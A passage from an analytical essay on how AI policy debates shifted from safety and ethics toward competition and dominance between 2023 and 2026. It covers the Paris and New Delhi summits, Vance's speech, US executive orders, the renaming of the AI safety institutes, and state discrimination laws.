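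A year later the US did sign the New Delhi Declaration, and ThePrint (2026) listed the UK, China and Russia among the other governments that endorsed it. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the declaration's themes, including wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, and economic growth. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 endorsements and notes that respect for national sovereignty is one of its principles. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only voluntary initiatives. It also quotes the declaration's description of secure and trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Governments at Bletchley wanted safety because AI might do terrible damage, but in New Delhi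 they wanted it partly because people won't use technology they distrust.

### Vance's speech

Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February, three weeks after taking office. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying he would discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which an earlier summit was named after. He then said that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free from ideological bias, and that the government would pursue growth that favours workers.

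Vance's speech fits Entman's account of framing well. The problem, for Vance, is that regulation will stop a new industrial revolution. He blames governments that are "too risk averse" and large companies that want rules for their own benefit. His remedy is to build power plants and chip factories. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and the word "won" implies that AI is a contest in which caution means falling behind.

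Vance's cleverest argument in the speech was about large companies. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent. There is a good economic reason to ask, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, and a large company can absorb it more easily than a start-up can. People on the ethics side had similar suspicions in 2023, when the heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction.

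But incumbents do not always want rules, and if governments should be suspicious when they ask for regulation, they should also be suspicious when they ask for less. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047. At the Paris summit, according to Adamson and Madhani, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more".

Vance used "bias" to mean political slant, whereas the ethics camp mostly uses it to mean that a system treats people worse because of their race or sex. His examples were image generators that depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. In his view, some of what developers had done to make AI fairer was itself bias that should be removed. He also connected political slant with the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, which he accused of policing "so-called misinformation". The administration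 later issued an order against "woke AI" in government.

Vance also addressed labour. He said AI would never replace human beings and criticised industry leaders who talked as if it would. He promised workers higher wages and "a seat at the table" in every major federal policy decision, but did not say who would represent them or what those representatives could decide. The ethics camp wants protection for workers because it expects employers to use AI against them, a harm Vance denied even as he offered workers a role in policy.

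Vance never named China in the speech, but his listeners almost certainly knew he meant it. He spoke of "hostile foreign adversaries" and of authoritarian regimes that export cheap cameras and 5G equipment, and warned that partnering with them means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He asked other countries to choose between American technology and technology from those regimes.

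Near the end he made a partial concession on safety. He recalled holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution, and said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. His argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he added, "but focus matters". Earlier he had promised to stop adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

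Vance accepted that AI could be dangerous, at least if an enemy had it. This covers one part of the safety camp's concern, the deliberate misuse of powerful models, but not the other, that a system might escape its builders' control, whichever country they live in. "Focus matters" is also a version of the 2023 distraction argument, except that Vance saw talk of harm in general as drawing attention from opportunity.

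### The refusals, and Europe's own turn

Vance's speech did not mention the Paris statement or explain why the US would not sign it. Amit Elazari, the head of the policy intelligence company OpenPolicy, attended the summit. In CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025), she said the administration's hesitation to sign international agreements was unsurprising because it was still working out its own policy. The American signature in New Delhi a year later fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the New Delhi text suited Washington better.

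Britain's refusal is harder to categorize, because Britain had hosted the safety summit. CyberScoop and the other outlets that mentioned the refusal gave no reason for it. Adamson and Madhani left Britain out and called the Trump administration "the glaring outlier". Mentioning a second refusal, from the country that had started the summit series, would have complicated their story about America against the rest.

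European leaders were less opposed to Vance than that story suggests. In *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Duball quotes French President Emmanuel Macron: "We will simplify." Macron also said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that AI had to be safe and that people needed to have confidence in it, then promised to cut red tape.

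Fortune's headline on the AP story shows how similar the two sides could sound. It put the quote "We have to cut red tape and we will" after Vance's name, but the story attributes it to von der Leyen.

She also announced €200 billion of AI investment. This was made up of €50 billion of public money and €150 billion that companies said they would invest over five years, according to *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) from DFRLab, the digital research lab of the Atlantic Council think tank.

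None of this repealed a law. Duball pointed out that a full reassessment of EU regulation was not yet under consideration, though the Commission was reportedly planning to drop some long-debated proposals. He also noticed that Vance had attacked the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, but never mentioned the AI Act. Macron presented Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without stifling it. The Europeans had accepted that they were in a race and that their rules might be slowing them down, but not that AI needed hardly any rules.

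### The case for putting advantage first

On the day of the speech, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a fuller case for Vance's position. Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy there, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to develop and sell new technology without first asking for approval. The law then deals with harms as they appear. Under the opposite approach, the precautionary principle, developers must show that a product is safe before they release it. Critics of precaution say its harms are easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a treatment that a rule delayed.

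R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* presents Europe as a warning. It argues that the EU kept adding digital rules over 25 years and failed to produce leading technology companies. It also argues that European rules burden American firms, and that if those firms weaken or withdraw, people will still want AI and Chinese suppliers can provide it. Governments that censor and spy on their citizens would then have more influence over what people everywhere can read and say. On this view, a law meant to protect privacy and civil rights could end up weakening both.

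This is the best form of the argument about China, because it doesn't depend on valuing American power for its own sake. It gives people who care about rights a reason to consider who would sell AI if American companies did not. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that claimed to have trained strong models very cheaply, made the question urgent in the weeks before the summit. American business had its own reasons to like the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue".

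The logic of this case is stronger than its evidence. The AI Act took effect only in August 2024, so it can't explain a quarter-century of European weakness. Older rules might, but the essay doesn't separate them from other possible causes, such as the difficulty of raising capital in Europe. DeepSeek is also an awkward example, because the American companies it caught up with had almost no AI-specific rules to slow them down. A defender of Vance could reply that a small lead makes every delay matter more. If so, it's important to measure how much delay a particular rule causes, which neither Vance nor R Street tries to do.

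A deeper disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If the worst outcome is that an authoritarian state gets the most powerful AI first, then speed protects everyone else, but it doesn't help much that Americans built the system if nobody can control it. Someone who takes both dangers seriously has to weigh one against the other. Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre covers only the first danger, because a sabre stays under the control of whoever holds it.

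R Street also exaggerated how much had changed. It portrayed the earlier summits as pessimistic and foreboding, and quoted Wired's description of Bletchley as a "doom-obsessed mess". But governments at Bletchley had called for pro-innovation regulation, and in Seoul they had put innovation in the declaration's title.

### Objections in Paris

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most prominent objection from the safety side. He called the summit "a missed opportunity", according to Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit*. He wanted governments to talk more about misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups and about the risks of powerful systems acting on their own. Vance's question about incumbents applies to Amodei, who had models to sell and competitors to worry about. But Vance's speech left out the danger of systems acting on their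 own, and a commercial motive wouldn't make Amodei's concern about it false.

Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, which works on voting rights and democracy, told CyberScoop that he saw no contradiction between competing and having the rules he wanted to protect elections. Other industries live with such rules, he said, and AI shouldn't be immune. His argument resembles the comparison with car manufacturers in the SB 1047 debate. It is a fair answer to the claim that any regulation paralyses an industry, though it doesn't show that a particular AI rule would cost companies little.

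More than 100 civil society organisations had a different complaint. They said in a joint statement before the summit that AI was already doing too much harm to people and the environment. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis publicised the statement in *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*. The organisations demanded an end to fossil fuels, limits on computing, responsible supply chains, a fair say for the people affected, and transparency. Vance had asked for more power plants, but these groups disputed whether the world should build at that scale.

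Duball reports that data protection authorities from Australia, France, Ireland, South Korea and the UK issued a joint statement at the summit on keeping AI compatible with privacy. They wanted developers to build in privacy from the start and offered to help companies reconcile innovation with individual rights.

Some people outside the administration liked the change of tone for different reasons. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which had objected to SB 1047, told Tech Brew that people had framed open-source AI as a risk a year earlier, but that world leaders now recognised openness as essential to safety, competition and public trust. She was defending open models partly as a way to make AI safer, so her comment doesn't fit on either side of a dispute between safety and innovation.

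### From global dominance to fifty states

On 23 January 2025, before Vance went to Paris, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". It uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of President Joe Biden's 2023 AI order, which had been revoked. It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever was an obstacle to the new policy.

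The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), repeated the aim of dominance and said that American AI must be free from "engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that the plan carried out the January policy of AI dominance and recommended a new centre in the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information about AI threats. The plan therefore included safety in the sense of national security, much as Vance's speech had.

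*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), an order that Trump signed on 23 July, extended the goal to other countries' markets. It called for the worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" to "secure our continued technological dominance". The order turned Vance's offer of the United States as the partner of choice into an export programme.

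Executive Order 14365, published in December as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by saying that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". Its policy section keeps January's phrase about global dominance, but where the earlier sentence gave the purposes of that dominance, starting with human flourishing, the new one says the US should achieve it through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

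The order also gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The main grounds suggested in the White House text are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already preempt it.

*The Patchwork Myth*, an April 2026 article in the conservative magazine Commonplace, quotes the administration's March 2026 legislative framework, which asked Congress for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". According to the article, the framework also included protections for children, communities and creators, a ban on censorship, and measures to help workers learn to use AI. By then the administration described its goal as a uniform and light set of rules.

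#### The patchwork argument

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued for uniform rules by pointing to about 1,200 state bills on AI, which he called "50 states going in 50 different directions". He said this patchwork would slow innovation and put the US behind China. The argument is strongest for general-purpose models. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so it may have to meet the strictest state's rules throughout the country. A large state such as California could then set national policy for people who never voted there. Small companies with few lawyers would find it hardest to keep up.

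An article in Commonplace replied that Sacks was counting the wrong thing. In 2025, states considered 1,136 AI bills and enacted 136, of which 26 regulated private companies' use or development of AI. The article draws on a survey of state laws by the Institute for Family Studies, which found that only 33 of the 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated private business. Many of the others funded research, set up task forces or clarified that laws against child pornography cover images made with AI. The states also agreed on more than Sacks acknowledged. At least six had passed laws similar to Maryland's, which stops health insurers from denying care solely on an AI system's recommendation, and Republican states such as Texas and Utah also had laws on commercial AI.

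These figures counter the claim that there were 1,200 different sets of rules, but they don't measure how burdensome the rules are. One broad law in a big market might matter more than 30 narrow ones. Commonplace accepts this about Colorado's AI Act, which would have required extensive reporting on discrimination risks. Dean Ball considered the act vague and very burdensome. But it hadn't taken effect, and Colorado was already revising it.

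The link to China is the weakest part of the patchwork argument. If so few state laws applied to AI companies, those laws could hardly have lost America its lead by then, so the argument depends on what states might do next. Congress wasn't persuaded in 2025. The Senate rejected a moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and negotiators dropped a second attempt from a defence bill.

### Countries in place of camps

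The four outlets' reports from Paris agree that something had changed, but they disagree about who was on which side.

Adamson and Madhani described a "three-way rift" between powers competing for dominance, in which America wants a free market, Europe wants strict rules, and China is expanding AI through state-backed companies. They quote Vance, von der Leyen, Macron, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, NATO admiral Pierre Vandier and Altman, but no named ethics or safety researcher and no one from a campaign group. Vandier warns that without some means of controlling AI, "we will lose control of everything". In the Washington Post's story of May 2023, scientists and activists had raised that concern.

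Mark Scott's analysis for DFRLab compares Bletchley in 2023 with Paris in 2025 and concludes that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers everywhere. It describes almost no opposing sides. Scott has Washington and Brussels moving in the same direction, which is hard to reconcile with AP's picture of Europe "tightening the reins". His account is closer to what European leaders actually said, while AP's is closer to the laws then on the books. But Scott overstates when he says that policymaking had until recently focused "almost exclusively on safety", a claim that neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text supports.

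CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, followed the form of the SB 1047 stories most closely. Its headline sets safety against deregulation, and the article quotes one expert who welcomed the shift and one who did not. The subheading adds competition with China, which Vance had not named. CyberScoop uses "safety" much more broadly than the safety camp does, associating it with efforts against deepfakes, malware, disinformation and social bias. Several of these are concerns of ethics researchers, who might not have called them safety.

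Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, also described Europe as moving towards the American position and Amodei as dissenting. To show that safety wasn't completely absent from the week, its reporter cited a new non-profit organisation, backed by Google, OpenAI and others, that would make tools against child abuse material. Across these few articles, "safety" could mean preventing extinction, stopping disinformation or protecting children online, and this vagueness made it easier to put everyone worried about AI on one side.

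The AP story shows most clearly how countries replaced camps in the coverage. This is partly because reporters at a summit of governments quote heads of government, just as reporters in Sacramento quote legislators and lobbyists. CyberScoop and Tech Brew still included people outside government. But a story about which country is ahead leaves very little space for the 2023 dispute between ethicists and "doomers", because countries don't fit into either camp.

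The pattern continued in New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the newsletter of Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, presented India as a counterweight to the US and China. It praised the summit for moving on from "theoretical hazards", a position in line with Ng's earlier opposition to SB 1047. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many people had hoped the meeting would help middle powers and keep the benefits of AI from going only to a handful of American and Chinese companies. The ethics camp had complained about concentrated corporate power for years, but this version of the complaint focused on the harm to countries.

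## The view that ethics was pushed out along with safety

In Paris, Vance dismissed AI safety as hand-wringing, but he also spoke about bias, and he wanted to remove some of the work developers had done to make their systems fairer. This was arguably worse for the ethics camp than being dropped from the agenda, as the safety camp had been, because its work against bias was now itself being called biased.

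People who think governments pushed the ethics camp out often combine three separate claims: that it lost government support, press attention, and the argument. A government can stop funding research on discrimination without refuting any of it, and newspapers can lose interest in researchers whose ideas are becoming law.

### A new research agreement

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. Under President Biden it housed the US AI Safety Institute and set up a consortium of more than 280 organisations to work on AI testing. Members sign a research agreement with NIST, and in early March 2025 the agency sent them a new version.

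Genevieve Smith, who runs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (2025) that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows Trump's executive order of January. Wired had broken the story a few weeks before Smith's article. NIST's edit is the best single piece of evidence that the two camps were pushed out together, because it removed both of their names.

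It's less clear how much research the edit stopped. Smith writes that the previous agreement encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* adds that this covered gender, race, age and economic inequality. But the 2023 template for the agreement contains no such request, so these reports may overstate what NIST had asked for. Members could also keep studying fairness with their own money. Still, the instruction was having some effect by April. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

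### From safety to security

Britain had moved first. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

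Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". He told UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In a letter to a select committee (2025), he wrote that others were already handling those matters. His account is hard to reconcile with the institute's original purpose. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* quotes former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who set it up in 2023 to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent their time, but he narrowed what the government had publicly promised.

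The US safety institute lost staff before it was renamed. Axios (2025) reported in February that it was a target of the administration's mass firings of probationary employees. The firings are weak evidence of hostility to AI safety in particular, because they affected the whole federal government and the institute was vulnerable: it was new, and most of its staff were still on probation. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing.

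The renaming of the AI Safety Institute is better evidence. In June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reported Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet most of the work he kept concerned national security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

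Lofgren had used that phrase against SB 1047, with discrimination and misinformation among her examples. Within a year, Lutnick was using it for risks that the safety camp had emphasized, which were close to what SB 1047 had called critical harm.

On 29 May 2026, NIST also renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, with a new emphasis on innovation and adoption. In the announcement, NIST describes six task groups, including a revived one on chemical and biological security. Another has "Bias Effects" in its title and covers misinformation, but its purpose is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It protects analysts from flawed models, rather than job applicants whom a model has helped to reject.

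NIST also controls how members describe the consortium in public. The approved sentence in its *AI Consortium FAQs* refers to "innovative and secure" AI, while the 2023 agreement used "trustworthy" and "responsible use".

The view that ethics was pushed out along with safety is only half right. Governments dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the safety camp's work, mainly on weapons and cyberattacks, though its worry about systems escaping human control is harder to find in these announcements. They dropped most of the ethics camp's work along with its language, because they were willing to keep studying AI risks only if they could describe them as threats to the nation, and a biased hiring tool doesn't fit that description.

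### The "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order that redefined the ethics camp's main concern. The camp uses "algorithmic discrimination" to mean automated decisions that treat people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex, and it wants developers to measure and correct the unequal results.

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), treats that kind of correction as the likely fault. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI", borrowing an adjective that the safety camp uses for human extinction. Its definition of DEI includes manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's output, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which many ethics researchers use to explain why a system discriminates. The definition also includes "discrimination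 on the basis of race or sex", so Trump was accusing the people who said they were fighting discrimination of discriminating themselves.

The legal effect is smaller than the language suggests. The order covers only large language models that federal agencies buy, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. Agencies must buy models that follow two principles:

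- **Truth-seeking:** a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its judgements, for example by publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives its model). A National Public Radio report carried by Michigan Public (2025) described a ban on contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. The text of the rule is more lenient, since a disclosed slant may be acceptable. But a company that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay the cost of removing its model, which gives a cautious supplier a reason to avoid anything that looks like DEI.

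Trump's supporters could point to a real failure, an image generator that had made the kind of historical error Vance complained about in Paris. The order is right that this made the generator's pictures less accurate, and the example makes it easy to think that fairness and accuracy are opposites.

Smith's evidence shows that correcting bias often doesn't conflict with accuracy. She and her colleagues asked image models for pictures of financial analysts, and only 16% of the results included women, although women hold 43.9% of those jobs in the US. Correcting this bias would make the model more accurate. In another study, her group compared ChatGPT's responses to ten varieties of English. For varieties other than standard American and British English, the responses contained 25% more demeaning content and showed 9% worse comprehension, which is a failure by the order's own standard.

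In harder cases, people disagree about what a model should be accurate about. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) cites a study of an algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate care. The algorithm gave Black patients less help than equally sick white patients. Its designers had trained it to predict what patients would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so it could predict spending accurately while misjudging how sick patients were. "Truth-seeking" doesn't settle whether the designers should have chosen spending or illness, and much of the ethics camp's work concerns such choices.

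#### Words that were still there

The AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the order, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Brookings compared the administration's approach to top-down censorship.

More than a year later, in August 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. In July, NIST was still publishing guidance that told organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when managing AI risks. The instruction also doesn't mention "harmful bias", which a trustworthy system must manage under the framework.

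Business groups had meanwhile defended the framework. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes their letter, which calls the framework "the cornerstone of trustworthy AI development". The associations did not ask the department to keep the passages on diversity. They had invested in a common procedure that works in many jurisdictions and didn't want to replace it. Some practices that the ethics camp helped to make normal, such as assessing a system's effects before using it, may survive because companies find them convenient.

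### Attention and argument

Reporters covered these changes. LBC and The Independent both put bias in their headlines about the British institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact found the rebranding "disappointing". These stories covered ethics because a government had dropped it, and they show experts reacting to a decision, which is a weaker position than setting the agenda.

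American coverage of the consortium's renaming in 2026 gave the subject less space. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) listed the public's earlier worries about AI as disrupted jobs, stolen intellectual property, misinformation and national security, but not discrimination. (The headline is wrong to call the consortium an oversight body, since it does research and has no oversight role.) These stories suggest that ethics researchers lost prominence without disappearing from the news, though there are too few of them to establish a trend.

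Alberto Romero, who writes the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, wrote an essay about how quiet the ethicists had become. Losing the argument is only one possible explanation. Researchers who depend on public money have a reason to avoid words that officials are deleting, and others may have moved their work to state legislatures or to campaigns that don't use the name "AI ethics".

The ethics camp did lose credibility on one point, its claim that AI was overrated. In 2023 its best-known members attacked "AI hype" as well as discrimination. Models then kept improving, and the British government was soon worrying about their use in making weapons. This gave people who knew the ethicists mainly for that claim a reason to stop listening to them.

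The claim about discrimination doesn't depend on the claim about hype. A more capable system can still discriminate, and it may do more damage because more employers and hospitals will trust it. On 21 March 2025, researchers released a statement affirming a scientific consensus that AI can worsen bias and discrimination. People who doubt the consensus were unlikely to sign, so the signatures alone are weak evidence of it, but the statement is based on a large body of peer-reviewed work. Academic research has also continued. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had thousands of ethics and safety papers to sort in 2026, although that total doesn't show which field was growing.

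The ethics camp's other argument of 2023, that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from present harm, has a mixed record. It fits Britain quite well, where Kyle's announcement put bias aside in favour of "the most serious risks", almost exactly what the DAIR statement had warned of.

In Washington, ethics research lost its federal support because the party that won the 2024 election thought the research was partisan. Concern about extinction had little to do with it. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National, promised to repeal Biden's AI order for imposing "radical left-wing ideas". The administration that carried out this promise had no more patience with the safety camp's warnings.

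### Colorado and other states

In 2024, while reporters were following SB 1047, Colorado passed the kind of law that the ethics camp had wanted. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, four days before the California Senate first passed Wiener's bill. The Colorado law covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It would have required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In August, California's legislators chose the same standard, reasonable care, for catastrophic harm.

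Companies never had to comply with Colorado's AI law. Polis had reservations when he signed it, and legislators later postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws singled it out, on the grounds that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The same month, Sacks called state laws on algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original law took effect.

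The change to Colorado's AI law looks like a clear defeat for the ethics camp, and federal pressure probably contributed. But the state's governor and legislators were having second thoughts well before the December order, and critics who accept the need for some state AI laws also found this one burdensome. Colorado replaced the law rather than repealing it outright.

Other states went ahead. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants. Texas also has a law on AI discrimination, but it requires proof of intent, which an unequal effect alone does not establish. The difference matters a great deal to the ethics camp because few companies set out to discriminate by software. The hospital algorithm would probably have been lawful under a test of intent. Several states have also restricted health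 insurers' use of AI to deny care, and in October 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts.

These laws are strong evidence that ethics still had some political support. But they are much narrower than the Colorado act, and each deals with a harm that a legislator can describe without using the word "ethics".

### Old concerns under new names

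Some of the ethics camp's concerns survived in the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which includes protections for children, communities and creators. Smith points out that the framework omits algorithmic discrimination. It also omits transparency, environmental effects, and privacy for anyone but children.

Some of these subjects had already come up in 2023. The DAIR statement objected to stolen data and exploited workers, and the framework has a section on copyright and calls for an "AI-ready" workforce. The civil society groups in Paris wanted limits on computing, and by 2026 even an administration that wanted more data centres thought it should offer something to the people living near them.

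In Entman's terms, the problem is still in the frame, but the cause and the remedy have changed. An "AI-ready" workforce learns to use the technology, whereas the ethics camp wants limits on what employers may do with it. Copyright protects people who own creative work, but not the poorly paid workers who label data. Safeguards for a town near a data centre don't address whether anyone should build on that scale, which is the question the Paris groups raised.

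The concerns that did best seem to be those in which anyone could imagine being the victim, such as chatbots that harm children or higher electricity bills. Discrimination harms some groups and not others, and an American politician who raises it is immediately in an argument about race and sex. This may explain why the federal framework included child safety but not algorithmic discrimination.

Whether these issues count as victories for the ethics camp depends partly on definitions. If every present harm belongs to ethics, any new law about AI and children or jobs would count as a victory. A stricter test is whether a law or news story also reflects the camp's view that companies and public bodies use AI to exercise power over people who can't easily refuse it. The White House framework mostly fails this test, but the Illinois law meets it because it limits what employers may do to applicants.

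## The view that ethics and safety groups became allies

By 2025 the ethics and safety camps had the same opponents in Washington and in much of the technology industry. Some people think this made them allies, and can point to bills and open letters that drew support from both. The camps also shared some demands from the start. The 2023 DAIR statement called for companies to disclose more and to be accountable for what their products do. SB 1047, a safety bill, would have required some of both from the largest developers.

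Groups can cooperate closely by running a joint campaign with a common plan and shared staff or money. They can cooperate more loosely by signing the same letter, which commits them to little beyond its text. They may also support or oppose the same bill separately, each for its own reasons. A joint campaign is the strongest evidence of an alliance and separate action is the weakest, but either can produce an impressive list of names.

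### SB 1047's supporters

SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund belongs to the safety camp. Encode Justice, a youth group, defended the bill mostly by citing the safety camp's concerns, such as biological weapons and attacks on the power grid. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive group that wants more people to share in the wealth AI creates.

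Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used anonymous sources among the bill's supporters for his account of the campaign. He credits the third sponsor with the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and writes that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine that sponsor's wish list with the safety camp's. The campaign was joint, but none of the bill's three sponsors was an ethics group.

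Safety groups took up one of the ethics camp's main subjects, corporate power. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an early draft of the bill, quotes the Future of Life Institute's advice to limit private donations to CalCompute. The institute feared that the most likely donors, the companies the bill would regulate, would gain influence over the project.

Most of the coalition's best-known members arrived in September 2024, after the bill had passed and while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published letters from three of them:

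- **SAG-AFTRA**, the screen actors' union, described the disasters that developers would have to test for, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and new bioweapons. It then turned to its members' own experience of fake pornography and stolen likenesses, and called the bill "a measured first step".
- **The National Organization for Women (NOW)** wrote that the dangers AI experts warned about would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women.
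- **Fund Her**, a political committee that helps to elect progressive women in California, warned of a race to build the first AI that thinks independently. After that, it argued, guardrails would come too late.

Alexander thought the letter made the union sound willing to support almost any bill against AI. This is a little unfair, because the letter described what SB 1047 would do. But the bill did nothing about stolen likenesses, and the union was supporting a separate bill on digital replicas.

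NOW's argument does more to connect the two camps, because it applies the ethics camp's usual question of who gets hurt to the safety camp's subject. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. After the veto, Nunes recalled in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* that Congress had failed to regulate social media early, and that people had used it as a weapon of hate against women and minorities.

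Social media came up in other letters too. ParentsTogether Action (2024) told Newsom that parents were "always playing catch up" with new threats to their children, and Fund Her made the same comparison. Some of this agreement may have come from the organisers. A campaign page for the bill, *Help spread the word!*, offered influencers talking points and draft scripts. This was not improper, but it makes similar arguments weaker evidence that the groups reached the same view independently.

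The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, list a broad coalition in their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It includes service, food and iron workers, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies and more than 180 artists. In a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the artists, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore". This was the safety camp's argument, although few people would have put the artists in that camp.

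The best evidence of agreement between the camps in 2024 is a less famous letter, dated 19 September, on the website of Nava Voices (2024), a voice actors' association. The association and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group close to the ethics camp that works on AI and human rights, asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on disclosing the data used to train generative AI. DAIR had demanded such disclosure in 2023. By supporting both bills, the Center treated it as compatible with SB 1047's safety rules for frontier models. Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047.

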